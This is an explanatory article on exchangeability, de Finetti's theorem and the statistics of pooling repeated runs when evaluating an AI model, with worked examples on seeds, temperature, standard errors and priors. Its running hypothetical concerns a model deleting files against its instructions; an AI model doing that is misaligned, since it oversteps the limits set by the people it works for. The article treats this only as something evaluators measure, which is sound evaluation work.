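# Exchangeability and the pooling of repeated runs of one AI model

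## Runs, copies and items in the evaluation of one model

Evaluators test a language model by giving it tasks and scoring the output. The same model can pass a task on one attempt and fail it on the next, so evaluators often repeat the task, count the failures and report a single rate. Combining outcomes this way is called pooling. A pooled rate is a fair summary only if the attempts are exchangeable, which in probability theory means that their order and identity carry no information about the outcomes.

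An item is a fixed prompt, task or scenario on which a model can be run repeatedly. A run is one execution of the model on one item, ending in a scored outcome. Running each item several times is now standard advice. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union, recommends it and leaves evaluators to weigh the number of runs against their budget.

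### How fixed weights give varying answers

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its weights are numbers set during training, and they stay the same throughout an evaluation. The computer uses the weights and the prompt to calculate a score, or logit, for every token in the model's vocabulary. It converts these logits into probabilities that sum to one and picks one token at random according to those probabilities. It appends the token to the text and repeats the calculation on the longer text until the answer is complete.

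A setting called the temperature controls how much chance enters the pick. If token i has logit zᵢ and the temperature T is above zero, the probability of picking that token is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. At T = 1 the formula leaves the model's ordinary probabilities alone. A lower temperature moves probability towards the leading tokens, and a higher one spreads it out. The machine-learning author Sebastian Raschka gives an example with five candidate tokens, whose probabilities at T = 1 are 0.50, 0.25, 0.15, 0.07 and 0.03. Halving the temperature has the effect of squaring each probability and rescaling, which gives 0.734, 0.183, 0.066, 0.014 and 0.003.

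With these numbers, two runs from the same prompt would start with different tokens about 66% of the time at T = 1 and about 42% at T = 0.5. Each token affects the probabilities of the tokens after it, so one early difference can put a run on a path that most other runs never take, and some of those paths end in failure.

Some services also remove unlikely tokens before picking one. A "top-k" setting of 3 would remove the last two tokens in the example, which together hold 10% of the probability. An evaluator looking for rare failures would then miss any that start only from one of those two tokens.

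The formula would divide by zero at temperature zero, so many services instead take the top-scoring token every time. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science points out that outputs can still vary because of effects such as batching, in which a provider processes several requests together.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against lowering the temperature to get steadier results unless the evaluator wants to study the model at that lower temperature. In one of Miller's examples, a model answers a set of true-or-false questions, and its probability of a correct answer at T = 1 is spread evenly between one third and one. Its average score at T = 1 is two thirds. At T = 0 the model always gives the likelier answer, so it gets every question right on which that probability was above one half, and the average rises to three quarters.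 The weights are the same in both cases, so a failure rate depends on the temperature as well as the model.

The random picks come from a pseudo-random number generator, a program that turns a starting number, the seed, into a long sequence of random-looking numbers. The same seed gives the same sequence. Cohere, a model developer, tells users that repeating a seed in consecutive requests will reproduce the same tokens, although later updates to the model may break the match. OpenAI promised only "mostly deterministic" outputs from its seed setting. Users in the forum thread *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?* now describe that setting as deprecated. Microsoft warns that outputs can still vary somewhat when the seed and the reported server configuration both match.

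Fixing the seed helps with debugging but not with measuring a failure rate, since 200 runs from one seed could amount to a single run recorded 200 times. An evaluator who wants 200 separate results has to let the seed vary.

### Copies and serving set-ups

A provider can load the same weights onto many machines. A copy is one loading of a set of weights on particular hardware. The serving set-up is everything the provider uses to run those weights: the hardware, the software, the numerical precision, the sampling settings and any hidden instructions placed before the user's prompt. It is close to what OpenAI's "system fingerprint" identifies, which is the combination of weights, infrastructure and configuration behind a response.

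Testers choose only some of the conditions of a run. According to AWS's *Claude Fable 5.1*, the documentation for an Anthropic model that Amazon's cloud service began offering in September 2026, the temperature must be 1.0, but customers can choose among five levels of reasoning effort. Separate classifiers block some requests about cybersecurity and the life sciences, so a refusal does not always come from the model itself. Under the global routing option, a request can go to a data centre anywhere in the world. Under the US option, a request that enters in northern Virginia may run there, in Ohio or in Oregon. A tester who sends 200 requests in an afternoon may well reach many copies of the model, without choosing which one handles each run.

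A model's name also does not specify how the model is served. The Network's guide cautions that providers may serve the same underlying model with "materially different capabilities". One reason is quantisation, which stores the weights at lower numerical precision to save memory and time. The guide recommends that evaluators record the provider and any serving details they know.

### Independence, identical distribution and conditional independence

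Two coin tosses are independent if learning the result of one does not change the probability of any result of the other. In symbols, P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B), where A is a result of the first toss and B a result of the second. Two tosses are identically distributed if heads has the same probability on both.

Either property can hold without the other. Tossing a fair coin and then a bent one gives independent results with different probabilities. Tossing a fair coin once and writing the result down twice gives two entries, each with a probability of one half for heads, but the first entry determines the second. Tosses with both properties are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.). Repeated tosses of one bent coin are also i.i.d., as long as nobody changes the way of tossing it.

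Conditional independence is slightly harder. Suppose a bag holds two coins that look alike, one landing heads 90% of the time and the other 10%. Someone draws a coin at random and tosses it repeatedly. For an observer who knows which coin it is, the tosses are i.i.d. For an observer who does not know, they are not independent. The first toss has a 50% chance of heads, and two heads in a row have probability

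½ × 0.9² + ½ × 0.1² = 0.41

so after one head the chance of another is 0.41 / 0.50, or 82%. The first toss has not altered the coin. It has given the observer evidence about which coin came out of the bag. The tosses are conditionally independent, which means independent given some further fact C, here the identity of the coin: P(A and B | C) = P(A | C) × P(B | C). Evaluators are usually in the position of the second observer, because they do not know a model's failure probability on an item before they test it.

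Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, contrasts language models with people, who cannot completely forget their earlier thoughts when they repeat a task. A model can answer the same question afresh, from the same weights and prompt, with new random numbers. This is a good reason to expect repeated pass-or-fail runs of one item to be close to i.i.d. tosses of one coin, provided that the serving set-up stays the same and no memory passes between runs.

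### The binomial standard error

If n runs are i.i.d. and each fails with probability p, the number of failures follows a binomial distribution, and the uncertainty of the observed failure rate is easy to calculate.

Score each failure as 1 and each pass as 0. A single score has mean p and variance p(1 − p), the variance being the average squared distance from the mean. Variances of independent quantities add up, so the total number of failures has variance np(1 − p). Dividing the total by n turns it into a rate and divides the variance by n², which leaves p(1 − p)/n. The square root of that is the standard error, a measure of how far the observed rate typically lies from p:

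SE = √( p(1 − p) / n )

Since p is unknown, evaluators substitute the observed rate for it. Miller gives this formula for pass-or-fail scores and takes 1.96 standard errors on either side of the rate as a 95% confidence interval. Because the standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of n, halving it takes four times as many runs.

Under the i.i.d. assumption, every run has the same p because the runs are identically distributed, and their variances add because they are independent. Without independence, the variance of the total also includes a covariance for each pair of runs, which measures how much their outcomes vary together. If runs tend to fail together, the true standard error is larger than the formula gives.

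### Two designs with the same failure rate

Suppose an evaluator wants to know how often a model deletes files against its instructions. Under design A, the evaluator writes one scenario and runs it 200 times. Six runs end in a deletion. Under design B, the evaluator writes 40 scenarios and runs each 5 times. Again six runs end in a deletion, but five of them are all the runs of a single scenario, and the sixth is one run of another scenario.

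| | Design A | Design B |
|---|---|---|
| Items | 1 | 40 |
| Runs of each item | 200 | 5 |
| Total runs | 200 | 200 |
| Failures | 6 | 6 |
| Items with at least one failure | 1 | 2 |
| Pooled failure rate | 3% | 3% |
| Pooled standard error | 1.2 percentage points | 1.2 percentage points |

Design B resembles ordinary practice. Meridian Labs' instructions for a tool that tests model behaviour include an example with five "epochs" of each scenario, an epoch being one pass through the items. *Scoring Metrics*, the UK AI Security Institute's documentation for its evaluation software Inspect, describes a default that averages the runs of each item and then averages across items. Design B's headline rate is still 3% under this default, because one of the forty scenarios has a failure rate of 100%, another has 20%, and the other 38 have zero.

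The standard error is √(0.03 × 0.97 / 200), or about 0.012, for both designs because the formula uses only the rate and the number of runs. Miller's interval is 0.6% to 5.4%. For pass-or-fail scores, UK AISI prefers the Wilson interval, which cannot fall below zero and works better when failures are rare. That interval is about 1.4% to 6.4% for both designs.

Taken at face value, design A's figure means that the model will delete files in about 3% of future runs of this scenario, within the margin of error. This is right only if the same failure probability applies to all 200 runs, regardless of copy or time, and to future runs. The tidyverse project, which maintains data-analysis software, tells evaluators that repeated runs of an item have "no systematic ordering effect". That may not be true of a model on a busy commercial service, and 200 runs on many copies may measure an average of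 several failure probabilities rather than a single one.

Design B's figure seems to cover more ground, but what it describes is less clear. *New Report*, published in February 2026 by NIST, the US standards agency, separates a model's performance on a fixed set of questions from its performance on the wider population of similar questions. The 3% might describe these 40 scenarios or file-handling tasks in general. Can a run of the scenario that failed all five times stand in for a run of one that never failed? Do 200 runs provide 200 separate pieces of evidence about file-handling tasks when the evaluator wrote only 40 scenarios?

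## Exchangeability, independence and sameness

Both designs in the file-deletion example reduce 200 outcomes to one number, six. This discards the order of the runs, which is harmless only if the order carries no information about failure. Exchangeability is the precise form of this condition.

### The definition

With failures scored as 1 and passes as 0, as before, write P(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) for the probability that n runs produce the record x₁, x₂, …, xₙ. The runs are exchangeable if

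P(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = P(xσ(1), xσ(2), …, xσ(n))

for every possible record and every reordering σ of the numbers 1 to n. In words, shuffling a record never changes its probability. With three runs, for example, the records 011, 101 and 110 must be equally probable, as Poirier (2010), in *Exchangeability, Representation Theorems, and Subjectivity*, illustrates. The definition places no such condition on 111 and 110, which contain different numbers of failures.

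Every run therefore has the same probability of failure, and every pair of runs has the same probability of failing together, however far apart they are. Bernardo and Smith (2000), in *Modelling*, describe exchangeability as a judgement that the labels on the observations are "uninformative".

Exchangeability is a strong condition. To assign a probability to every possible record of 200 pass-or-fail runs, an evaluator would need 2²⁰⁰ − 1 separate numbers. Under exchangeability 200 are enough, because the probability of a record depends only on its total number of failures. Poirier also gives an equivalent definition, due to Persi Diaconis and David Freedman, in which all orders with the same total are equally probable. Six failures can be arranged among 200 runs in about 82 billion ways. If the runs are exchangeable, these arrangements are all equally probable, so an evaluator who reports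 only that there were six failures leaves out nothing that bears on the failure rate.

An infinite sequence is exchangeable if every finite set of observations from it is exchangeable. Nobody performs infinitely many runs, and *Exchangeability and randomness for infinite and finite sequences* (Vovk, 2025) recounts that the mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov objected to infinite sequences for that reason. Bernardo and Smith use them because any upper limit on the number of future observations would be hard to set and somewhat arbitrary.

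The two versions differ, as an example from Bernardo and Smith shows. They take three results of which exactly two are ones, with 011, 101 and 110 each having probability one third. These results are exchangeable, but no fourth result can be added that keeps the set exchangeable. If one could, any three of the four would have to contain exactly two ones. That is impossible if all four results are the same, because any three would then contain either three ones or none. It is also impossible if the results are mixed, because leaving out a one and leaving out a zero give different totals, which cannot both be two. An evaluator who wants to draw conclusions about future runs therefore needs more than exchangeability among the existing runs.

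### Urns, coins and chains

I.i.d. runs are always exchangeable, because the probability of a record is a product with one factor for each run, and the order of the factors does not affect the product. But exchangeable runs need not be i.i.d.

Suppose an evaluator has ten saved transcripts, three of which show a failure, and reads each one once in random order. The chance of a failure and then a pass is 3/10 × 7/9, or 7/30, and the chance of a pass and then a failure is 7/10 × 3/9, also 7/30. Reordering the results of a longer record doesn't change its probability either, so the readings are exchangeable. They are also dependent, because the second transcript has a 3/10 chance of showing a failure before the evaluator reads anything, but a 2/9 chance after the first has shown a failure.

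Random shuffling makes any sequence exchangeable, but Vovk warns that the result "may be very far from being IID". For example, seven shuffled cards numbered 1 to 7 always show seven different numbers, whereas seven i.i.d. draws from those numbers would all differ at most 0.6% of the time. The gap is much smaller for pass-or-fail data, but the warning still applies. An evaluator who shuffles a log of runs before analysing it hides any pattern over time without removing its cause.

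Pólya's urn is a stranger case, because each draw changes what comes next. The urn starts with one red ball and one blue ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back and adds another of the same colour. After one red draw, the chance of red rises from 1/2 to 2/3. Two reds and a blue nevertheless have the same probability in any order:

- red, red, blue: 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/12
- red, blue, red: 1/2 × 1/3 × 2/4 = 1/12
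- blue, red, red: 1/2 × 1/3 × 2/4 = 1/12

The denominators are always 2, 3 and 4, because the urn gains one ball per draw. The numerators are always 1 and 2 for the reds and 1 for the blue, whatever the order of the draws. The argument works for any starting numbers and any length of record.

The exchangeability of Pólya's urn depends on its exact rule. If each red draw added two red balls and each blue draw still added one blue ball, red then blue would have probability 1/2 × 1/4 = 1/8, and blue then red 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6. *A survey of random processes with reinforcement* calls the exchangeability of the original urn "a stroke of luck". Poirier cites a proof that an exchangeable urn process must be Pólya's, i.i.d. or deterministic. An evaluator whose runs share a memory, so that one failure makes another more likely, should not expect different orders of the same results to be equally likely.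 But Pólya's urn shows that outcomes can be exchangeable even when earlier results physically alter later ones.

The earlier bag with a 90% coin and a 10% coin involves no such physical effect. Two heads and a tail have probability

½ × 0.9² × 0.1 + ½ × 0.1² × 0.9 = 0.045

in any order, so the tosses are exchangeable, even though they are not independent for an observer who does not know which coin is in use.

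*Exchangeable Random Sequences* (2012) works through the same case with coins that land heads 75% and 25% of the time. After h heads in n tosses, the odds in favour of the 75% coin are 3 raised to the power 2h − n, which is the number of heads minus the number of tails. Two heads and no tails give odds of 9 to 1 and a 70% chance that the next toss is heads. Five heads and three tails, in any order, give the same odds and the same forecast.

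Bernardo and Smith point out that full independence would make this kind of learning impossible. If an evaluator's own probabilities treated the runs as independent, 199 failures in a row would leave the forecast for the 200th run unchanged. But statisticians who treat the failure probability as a fixed but unknown number call the runs independent and still use the record to estimate that number. O'Neill (2009), in *Exchangeability, Correlation, and Bayes' Effect*, argues that their standard model also rests on exchangeability, usually implicitly.

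A Markov chain is a process in which the next outcome depends only on the current one. Suppose a busy service tends to stay in a bad state once it enters one, so a run fails with probability 55% if the previous run failed and 5% if it passed. If the first run fails with probability 10%, so does every later run, because 0.1 × 0.55 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.1. The chain is stationary, meaning that its probabilities do not depend on when observation starts, and its outcomes are identically distributed. But fail, fail, pass has probability 0.1 × 0.55 × 0.45, or about 2.5%, while fail, pass, fail has probability 0.1 × 0.45 × 0.05, or about 0.2%. The same outcomes are eleven times as probable in one order as in the other, so the runs are not exchangeable.

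This failure of exchangeability is easy to miss because the overall rate is steady at 10% and a fail followed by a pass is as probable as a pass followed by a fail. An evaluator can detect it only by looking at three or more runs together, or by comparing neighbouring runs with runs further apart.

The table compares these cases with the fair coin followed by a bent one. The last column gives the correlation between the first two outcomes, which is their covariance rescaled to lie between −1 and 1.

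| Case | Identically distributed | Independent | Exchangeable | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated tosses of one known coin | Yes | Yes | Yes | 0 |
| A fair coin, then a bent coin | No | Yes | No | 0 |
| Ten transcripts read without replacement | Yes | No | Yes | −0.11 |
| Pólya's urn, starting with one ball of each colour | Yes | No | Yes | 0.33 |
| One coin from the bag (90% or 10%) | Yes | No | Yes | 0.64 |
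| The busy service | Yes | No | No | 0.50 |

O'Neill proves that observations from an infinite exchangeable sequence never have a negative correlation. The transcripts can have one because the pile runs out.

### Two hundred runs from one seed

Suppose an evaluator runs one item 200 times with the same seed on fully deterministic software, so every run produces the same text and score. Before the first run, the evaluator does not know the score and assigns failure a probability q. The record will be either 200 failures, with probability q, or 200 passes, with probability 1 − q. Reordering either record leaves it unchanged, so the runs are exchangeable.

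They are also perfectly correlated, since the first outcome settles the other 199. O'Neill's formula for pass-or-fail outcomes gives the same answer. The correlation between any two of them is

Var(θ) / ( Var(θ) + E[θ(1 − θ)] )

where θ is the latent rate, the unknown failure probability given which the runs are i.i.d., Var is the variance and E the average over the possible values of θ. With one seed and deterministic software, θ can only be 0 or 1. The product θ(1 − θ) is then always zero, and the correlation is 1.

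The cost shows up in the variance of the observed failure rate. If n runs each fail with probability p and every pair has correlation ρ, the variance is

( p(1 − p) / n ) × ( 1 + (n − 1)ρ )

At ρ = 0 this is the ordinary binomial variance, which shrinks as n grows. At ρ = 1 it is p(1 − p), the variance of a single run, however large n is.

Suppose all 200 runs pass. If they were i.i.d., the evaluator could rule out a failure probability above about 1.5% with 95% confidence, because a model with a higher rate would produce 200 straight passes less than 5% of the time. If all the runs share one seed, the evaluator can rule out only rates above 95% with the same confidence, because a model that fails on 95% of seeds has a 5% chance of passing on the one the evaluator chose, and it then passes all 200 times.

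How much evidence a count provides also depends on the question. Two hundred tosses of one coin from the bag leave almost no doubt about which kind of coin it is, but they amount to only one draw for estimating what share of the coins in the bag are 90% coins. The tosses are exchangeable in both cases, so an evaluator can replace the full record with a count. The evaluator still has to work out separately how many independent pieces of evidence that count contains for the question being asked.

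### What an evaluator asserts

The definition refers only to a probability assignment, not to the coins, machines or runs that the probabilities are about. Fortini and Petrone stress in *Exchangeability, prediction and predictive modeling in Bayesian statistics* that for Bruno de Finetti, the Italian mathematician who made the idea central to statistics, exchangeability expressed what a person knows and was not a physical property of the sequence. Their example is an urn whose mix of colours is fixed but unknown. Although nobody picked the mix at random, an observer's probabilities for the draws have the same form as if someone had.

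Two people can therefore disagree about exchangeability without either making a mistake. Suppose a provider's engineer knows that the last 100 of an evaluator's 200 runs went to machines using lower numerical precision, and expects more failures from those runs. The engineer's probabilities are not exchangeable across the 200 runs. The evaluator's may be, until the engineer mentions the change. After that, the evaluator might still treat the runs as exchangeable within each half, which is a form of partial exchangeability. Bernardo and Smith give a similar example, in which the odd-numbered tosses use a metal drawing pin and the even-numbered tosses use a plastic-coated one.

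This makes exchangeability easiest to accept for the person who knows least. Poirier quotes a textbook by Andrew Gelman and colleagues: "In practice, ignorance implies exchangeability." An evaluator who has not asked how a service routes requests can honestly judge the runs exchangeable, but a reader who has asked has no reason to agree. Poirier accepts that such assumptions are neither true nor false, and says the skill is in choosing ones that other researchers are willing to consider. Draper, Hodges and colleagues (1993), in *Exchangeability and Data Analysis*, disagree with the subjective account's starting point. They hold that judgements of similarity are more basic than judgements of probability, and that statisticians rely on similarity even when no probability model is available.

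Schools can differ a great deal and still be exchangeable for someone who has no information about which ones are better. In 1972 the statistician Oscar Kempthorne questioned the use of an exchangeable model for schools, arguing that records show schools differ widely. The blog post *Understanding exchangeability in statistical modeling* (2022) replies that Kempthorne was "completely wrong to think that 'exchangeable' meant 'identical.'" Anyone who has information about which schools are better can add it to the model.

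A judgement of exchangeability must also specify a quantity and a set of runs. Lindley and Novick (1979), in *The Role of Exchangeability in Inference*, define units as exchangeable in a particular variable, and note that the same units may not be exchangeable in another. For example, if the service slows down every afternoon, runs could be exchangeable in whether they fail but not in how long they take. They regard inference as a step from the data to one further unit, which must be exchangeable with the rest. For an evaluator with 200 test runs, that unit is the 201st run, which may take place next month or on a customer's account. The evaluator can reasonably judge the 200 runs exchangeable with one another but not with the 201st.

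Adopting exchangeability also commits an analyst to a way of responding to the results. A reader commenting under the blog post compares two records of 24 outcomes, each with twelve ones. The ones are scattered in the first record, while in the second they form a single block followed by nine zeros. Anyone who holds the outcomes exchangeable must make the same forecast for the 25th from either record. The commenter adds that a strict Bayesian who starts with exchangeability can never abandon it, whatever the data. The commenter also gives the practical answer, which is to adopt the model tentatively and drop it "when data rebel".

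If the six failures in design A were the last six runs, most evaluators would suspect that something had changed, and would put the 201st run's chance of failure far above 3%. Under exchangeability, that arrangement is exactly as probable as any other arrangement of the six failures, and the forecast is the same as if they were scattered. Only 195 of the 82 billion possible arrangements put all six failures in a row. An evaluator who would change the forecast after seeing one of these did not fully believe that the order was uninformative, and should look at the order before reporting the count.

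## De Finetti's theorem and the latent failure rate

An evaluator who judges runs exchangeable assumes only that their order does not matter. Reporting a failure rate seems to assume more, because it suggests that every run fails with some fixed probability, which the failure count estimates. De Finetti's theorem shows that anyone who judges an unlimited sequence of pass-or-fail runs exchangeable assigns the same probabilities as someone who thinks the runs are i.i.d. with an unknown failure rate.

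### The theorem

Take an infinite exchangeable sequence of outcomes, with 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass. Gavalakis, Johnson and Kontoyiannis (2024), in *Finite de Finetti bounds in relative entropy*, state the theorem as follows, apart from small changes of notation. There is exactly one probability distribution μ on the numbers from 0 to 1 such that, for every n and every record of n runs with s failures,

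P(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = ∫₀¹ θˢ (1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ˢ dμ(θ)

The expression θˢ(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ˢ is the probability of the record if the runs are independent and each fails with probability θ, the latent rate. The integral averages this probability over all possible latent rates, weighted by the mixing distribution μ.

The exchangeable cases from the previous section that can go on without end all fit the formula.

| Case | Mixing distribution |
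|---|---|
| Repeated tosses of one known coin | All the weight on one rate |
| One coin from the bag (90% or 10%) | Half the weight on 0.9 and half on 0.1 |
| Runs from one seed on deterministic software | Weight q on 1 and 1 − q on 0 |
| Pólya's urn, starting with one ball of each colour | Even weight on all rates from 0 to 1 |

The last row is surprising because every draw changes the contents of Pólya's urn, yet an observer who saw only the colours could not tell the urn from a coin whose bias someone had picked uniformly between 0 and 1. For example, the coin's probability of two reds and a blue in a given order is the integral of θ²(1 − θ) from 0 to 1, which is 1/3 − 1/4, or 1/12. This matches the probability calculated earlier from the urn's rule.

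De Finetti presented the result at a mathematical congress in Bologna in 1928 and published it in 1930 (Mundici, 2021, *De Finetti for Mathematics Undergraduates*). The first proof used Fourier analysis. Cifarelli and Regazzini (1996), in *De Finetti’s Contribution to Probability and Statistics*, credit the simpler argument below to Aleksandr Khinchin, who published it in 1932.

### The urn proof

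Suppose an evaluator has made n runs and has a record with s failures in it. Treat these runs as the start of a longer exchangeable sequence of N runs, and let M be the unknown number of failures in the longer sequence. The probability of the record is then a weighted average over the possible values of M:

P(record) = Σ P(record | M) × P(M)

Now suppose M is known. Write C(N, M) for the number of ways to place M failures among N runs. Exchangeability makes all these arrangements equally probable. An arrangement begins with the evaluator's record if the other M − s failures fall among the other N − n runs, which can happen in C(N − n, M − s) ways. Therefore

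P(record | M) = C(N − n, M − s) / C(N, M)

This is the probability of getting the same record by drawing without replacement from an urn of N balls, M of them red, where red stands for failure.

As N grows while n stays the same, drawing without replacement becomes almost the same as drawing with replacement, because taking a few balls out of a very large urn hardly changes the mix. If 30% of the balls are red, the chance of drawing red, red, black is 0.0583 with 10 balls, 0.0628 with 100 and 0.0630 with 1,000. With replacement it is 0.3² × 0.7, or 0.063. In general, P(record | M) approaches θˢ(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ˢ, where θ is the share of red balls, M/N.

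The weights P(M) also settle down as N grows, because the share of failures in an exchangeable sequence converges. The expected squared gap between the share in the first n runs and the share in the first N runs is at most 1/(4n), however large N is. The distribution of M/N therefore approaches a limit, the mixing distribution μ, and the sum over M becomes the integral in the theorem. Mundici proves this limiting step in full using little more than counting.

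The proof also shows that the latent rate is the share of failures that the sequence would approach if it never ended.

Schwarz (2025) points out in *De Finetti's Gambit* that the theorem assumes the probability of the first n outcomes does not depend on N, the total number of runs. An evaluator violates this assumption if learning that the budget allows 2,000 runs would change their forecast for the first 200.

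### Sequences that come to an end

The theorem can fail for a finite sequence. For example, an urn holds one red ball and one black ball, and both are drawn, one after the other. Red then black and black then red each have probability one half, so the draws are exchangeable. Two reds are impossible, so if the integral formula held, the average of θ² would be zero and θ would be 0 with certainty. Two blacks are also impossible, so the average of (1 − θ)² would be zero and θ would be 1 with certainty. No mixing distribution satisfies both conditions.

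Kerns and Székely (2006), in *Definetti’s Theorem for Abstract Finite Exchangeable Sequences*, prove that the formula always holds if the weights can be negative. For the two balls, the weights are −1/2 on a rate of 0, −1/2 on a rate of 1, and 2 on a rate of 1/2. These add up to one and give the right probability for every record. But a degree of belief can't be negative, so the weights no longer describe uncertainty about a latent failure rate.

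The error is small when the observed runs are a small part of a long exchangeable sequence. Diaconis and Freedman (1980) bounded this error in *Finite Exchangeable Sequences*. If n pass-or-fail runs are the first part of an exchangeable sequence of N, some mixture of i.i.d. sequences gives every event involving those n runs a probability within 2n/N of the true one. (They state the bound as 4n/N because they define distance as twice the largest gap in probability.) They also showed that no bound can shrink at a faster rate than n/N.

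For 200 runs out of a possible 100,000, the gap is at most 0.4 percentage points. For 200 out of 1,000, the bound is 40 percentage points, which guarantees very little.

An evaluator who reads saved transcripts is drawing from a finite urn. The infinite version of the theorem usually suits fresh runs better, because they don't come from a fixed supply. Seeds are a partial exception. If the software is deterministic, each seed leads to one fixed score, and an evaluator who never repeats a seed is drawing without replacement from the set of all seeds. There are about 4.3 billion 32-bit seeds, so the bound for 200 runs is below one in ten million. If the seeds come from a list of 250 prepared in advance, the bound exceeds one and guarantees nothing about how well the i.i.d. model fits the results.

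### The covariance of two runs

The theorem gives a short derivation of O'Neill's result that infinite exchangeable sequences never have negative correlations. Let Xᵢ and Xⱼ be the outcomes of any two runs. Given the latent rate, each fails with probability θ and both fail with probability θ². Averaging over the mixing distribution gives

E[Xᵢ] = E[Xⱼ] = E[θ] and E[XᵢXⱼ] = E[θ²]

The covariance is the second quantity minus the product of the two means:

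Cov(Xᵢ, Xⱼ) = E[θ²] − (E[θ])² = Var(θ)

A variance cannot be negative, so the covariance cannot be either. For the coin from the bag, θ is always 0.4 away from its mean of 0.5, which gives a covariance of 0.16. Dividing by the variance of a single toss, 0.25, gives the correlation of 0.64 in the earlier table.

Kerns and Székely give a second argument that does not need the theorem. The factor 1 + (n − 1)ρ in the earlier variance formula cannot be negative, so the correlation ρ must be at least −1/(n − 1). For ten transcripts the limit is −1/9, and the example with three failures reaches it exactly. A correlation of −0.01 is possible only in a sequence of up to about 100 runs. The limit approaches zero as n grows, so an infinite sequence cannot have a negative correlation.

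The binomial standard error treats the runs as independent, which they are given θ, and it measures how far the observed rate typically falls from θ. The positive covariance between runs reflects the evaluator's uncertainty about θ and does not invalidate the standard error. Design A's standard error of 1.2 percentage points is therefore a sound measure of the typical distance between the observed 3% and the latent rate, provided that the runs are exchangeable.

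### Learning from six failures in 200 runs

The evaluator has to choose the mixing distribution before looking at the data, because the theorem does not determine it. Bayesian statisticians call this choice the prior. The Beta distributions are a convenient family, with density proportional to θᵃ⁻¹(1 − θ)ᵇ⁻¹ for positive numbers a and b. Setting both a and b to 1 gives the uniform prior, which spreads its weight evenly from 0 to 1.

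Design A had 6 failures and 194 passes. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior density by the probability of the record, θ⁶(1 − θ)¹⁹⁴. Since the uniform prior is constant, the updated density is proportional to θ⁶(1 − θ)¹⁹⁴, a Beta distribution with a = 7 and b = 195. The probability that the next run fails is the mean of this distribution:

P(next run fails) = ∫₀¹ θ⁷(1 − θ)¹⁹⁴ dθ / ∫₀¹ θ⁶(1 − θ)¹⁹⁴ dθ

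For whole numbers j and k, the integral of θʲ(1 − θ)ᵏ from 0 to 1 is j! k! / (j + k + 1)!. The top integral is therefore 7! 194! / 202! and the bottom one is 6! 194! / 201!. Their ratio is 7/202, or about 3.5%.

About 95% of the updated distribution lies between 1.4% and 6.4%, nearly the same range as the Wilson interval for these data. The evaluator is also much less uncertain about θ than before the test, so the correlation between any two runs has fallen from 1/3 to 1/203 for future runs.

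With a general Beta(a, b) prior, the same calculation gives (s + a) / (n + a + b) after s failures in n runs. The prior works like a + b imaginary earlier runs, a of which failed. Huttegger (2016), in *The Problem of Analogical Inference in Inductive Logic*, notes that the philosopher Rudolf Carnap derived the same rule from postulates about prediction.

The prior matters much more with five runs than with 200. The table compares the uniform prior with one for an evaluator who expects failures to be rare.

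| Prior | Forecast before any runs | After 0 failures in 5 | After 5 failures in 5 | After 6 failures in 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a = 1, b = 1 | 50% | 14% | 86% | 3.5% |
| a = 1, b = 99 | 1% | 1.0% | 5.7% | 2.3% |

The uniform prior implies a 50% chance that the first run ends in a deletion. Few people testing a commercial model would accept that forecast, even though the prior sounds neutral. Under the second prior, by contrast, the forecast is still only 5.7% after a scenario has failed five times out of five, and most evaluators would take this as a sign that the prior was wrong for that scenario.

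More data cannot correct some priors. Suppose an evaluator is certain that the latent rate is either 10% or 90%, as with the bag of coins. Six failures in 200 runs make 10% overwhelmingly more probable than 90%, so the forecast for the next run is 10%. It stays there even if the observed rate remains at 3% for another thousand runs, because the evaluator gave no weight to any rate near 3%.

Cifarelli and Regazzini set out de Finetti's proof that, under exchangeability, forecasts and observed frequencies almost certainly converge in the long run. But "almost certainly" refers to the evaluator's own probabilities. The evaluator with the two-rate prior considers it practically impossible for the frequency to stay at 3%, so if it does, the theorem doesn't guarantee that the forecasts will match it. In *Unknown Probabilities, Bayesianism, and de Finetti's Representation Theorem*, Hintikka (1970)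 similarly cautions that although exchangeability helps explain learning from experience, it remains unclear exactly which probability assignments count as rational learning.

### Whether the latent rate is real

De Finetti regarded probabilities as degrees of belief, so in his view the "true" failure rate that evaluators often attribute to a model does not exist. Hintikka quotes him calling the usual definition of independent events with a fixed but unknown probability "nebulous and unsatisfactory". With his theorem, a statistician can start from exchangeable beliefs about outcomes and obtain θ mathematically, without assuming that such a probability exists. In a 1974 preface, which the blog post *PROBABILITY DOES NOT EXIST (Part IV)* reproduces, de Finetti described the result as a bridge between the subjective approach and the old one.

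De Finetti's formula for Pólya's urn contains a latent rate θ even though the urn has no fixed mix of colours, so a θ in the formula is not evidence that a fixed physical rate produced the outcomes.

Some probabilities nevertheless look like facts about the world. Gillies, in *The subjective theory*, cites the chance of a given result from a carefully tested die and the chance that an atom of a uranium isotope decays within a year, which physicists can work out from textbook figures. Frank Ramsey, who developed the subjective theory independently of de Finetti, accepted that such cases involve a second, objective kind of probability. De Finetti tried to explain all such cases as beliefs with the right symmetry. Berkovitz, in *On de Finetti’s instrumentalist philosophy of probability*, defends de Finetti's position and considers the standard objections largely unfounded.

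Persi Diaconis and Brian Skyrms sided with de Finetti in a 2017 book on chance. Schwarz quotes their conclusion that "if we dispense with objective chance, nothing is lost", since the mathematics of learning from data stays the same. *Chance is in the Map, not the Territory*, a forum post based on Skyrms's work, claims only that people can reason about chances without believing in them. One commenter objected that this does not prove that the world contains no chances. A co-author of the post agreed, and added that some theories of quantum mechanics treat chance as fundamental.

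Schwarz thinks de Finetti solved a real problem, which is to explain why we can learn from coin tosses. On de Finetti's account, chance is not a basic physical quantity, and the rule for learning from the tosses follows from exchangeable beliefs. If chance were such a quantity, like a dial that a creator sets before choosing how each toss lands, any setting between 0 and 1 would be compatible with any sequence of heads and tails. It would then be unclear why the tosses should be evidence about the setting.

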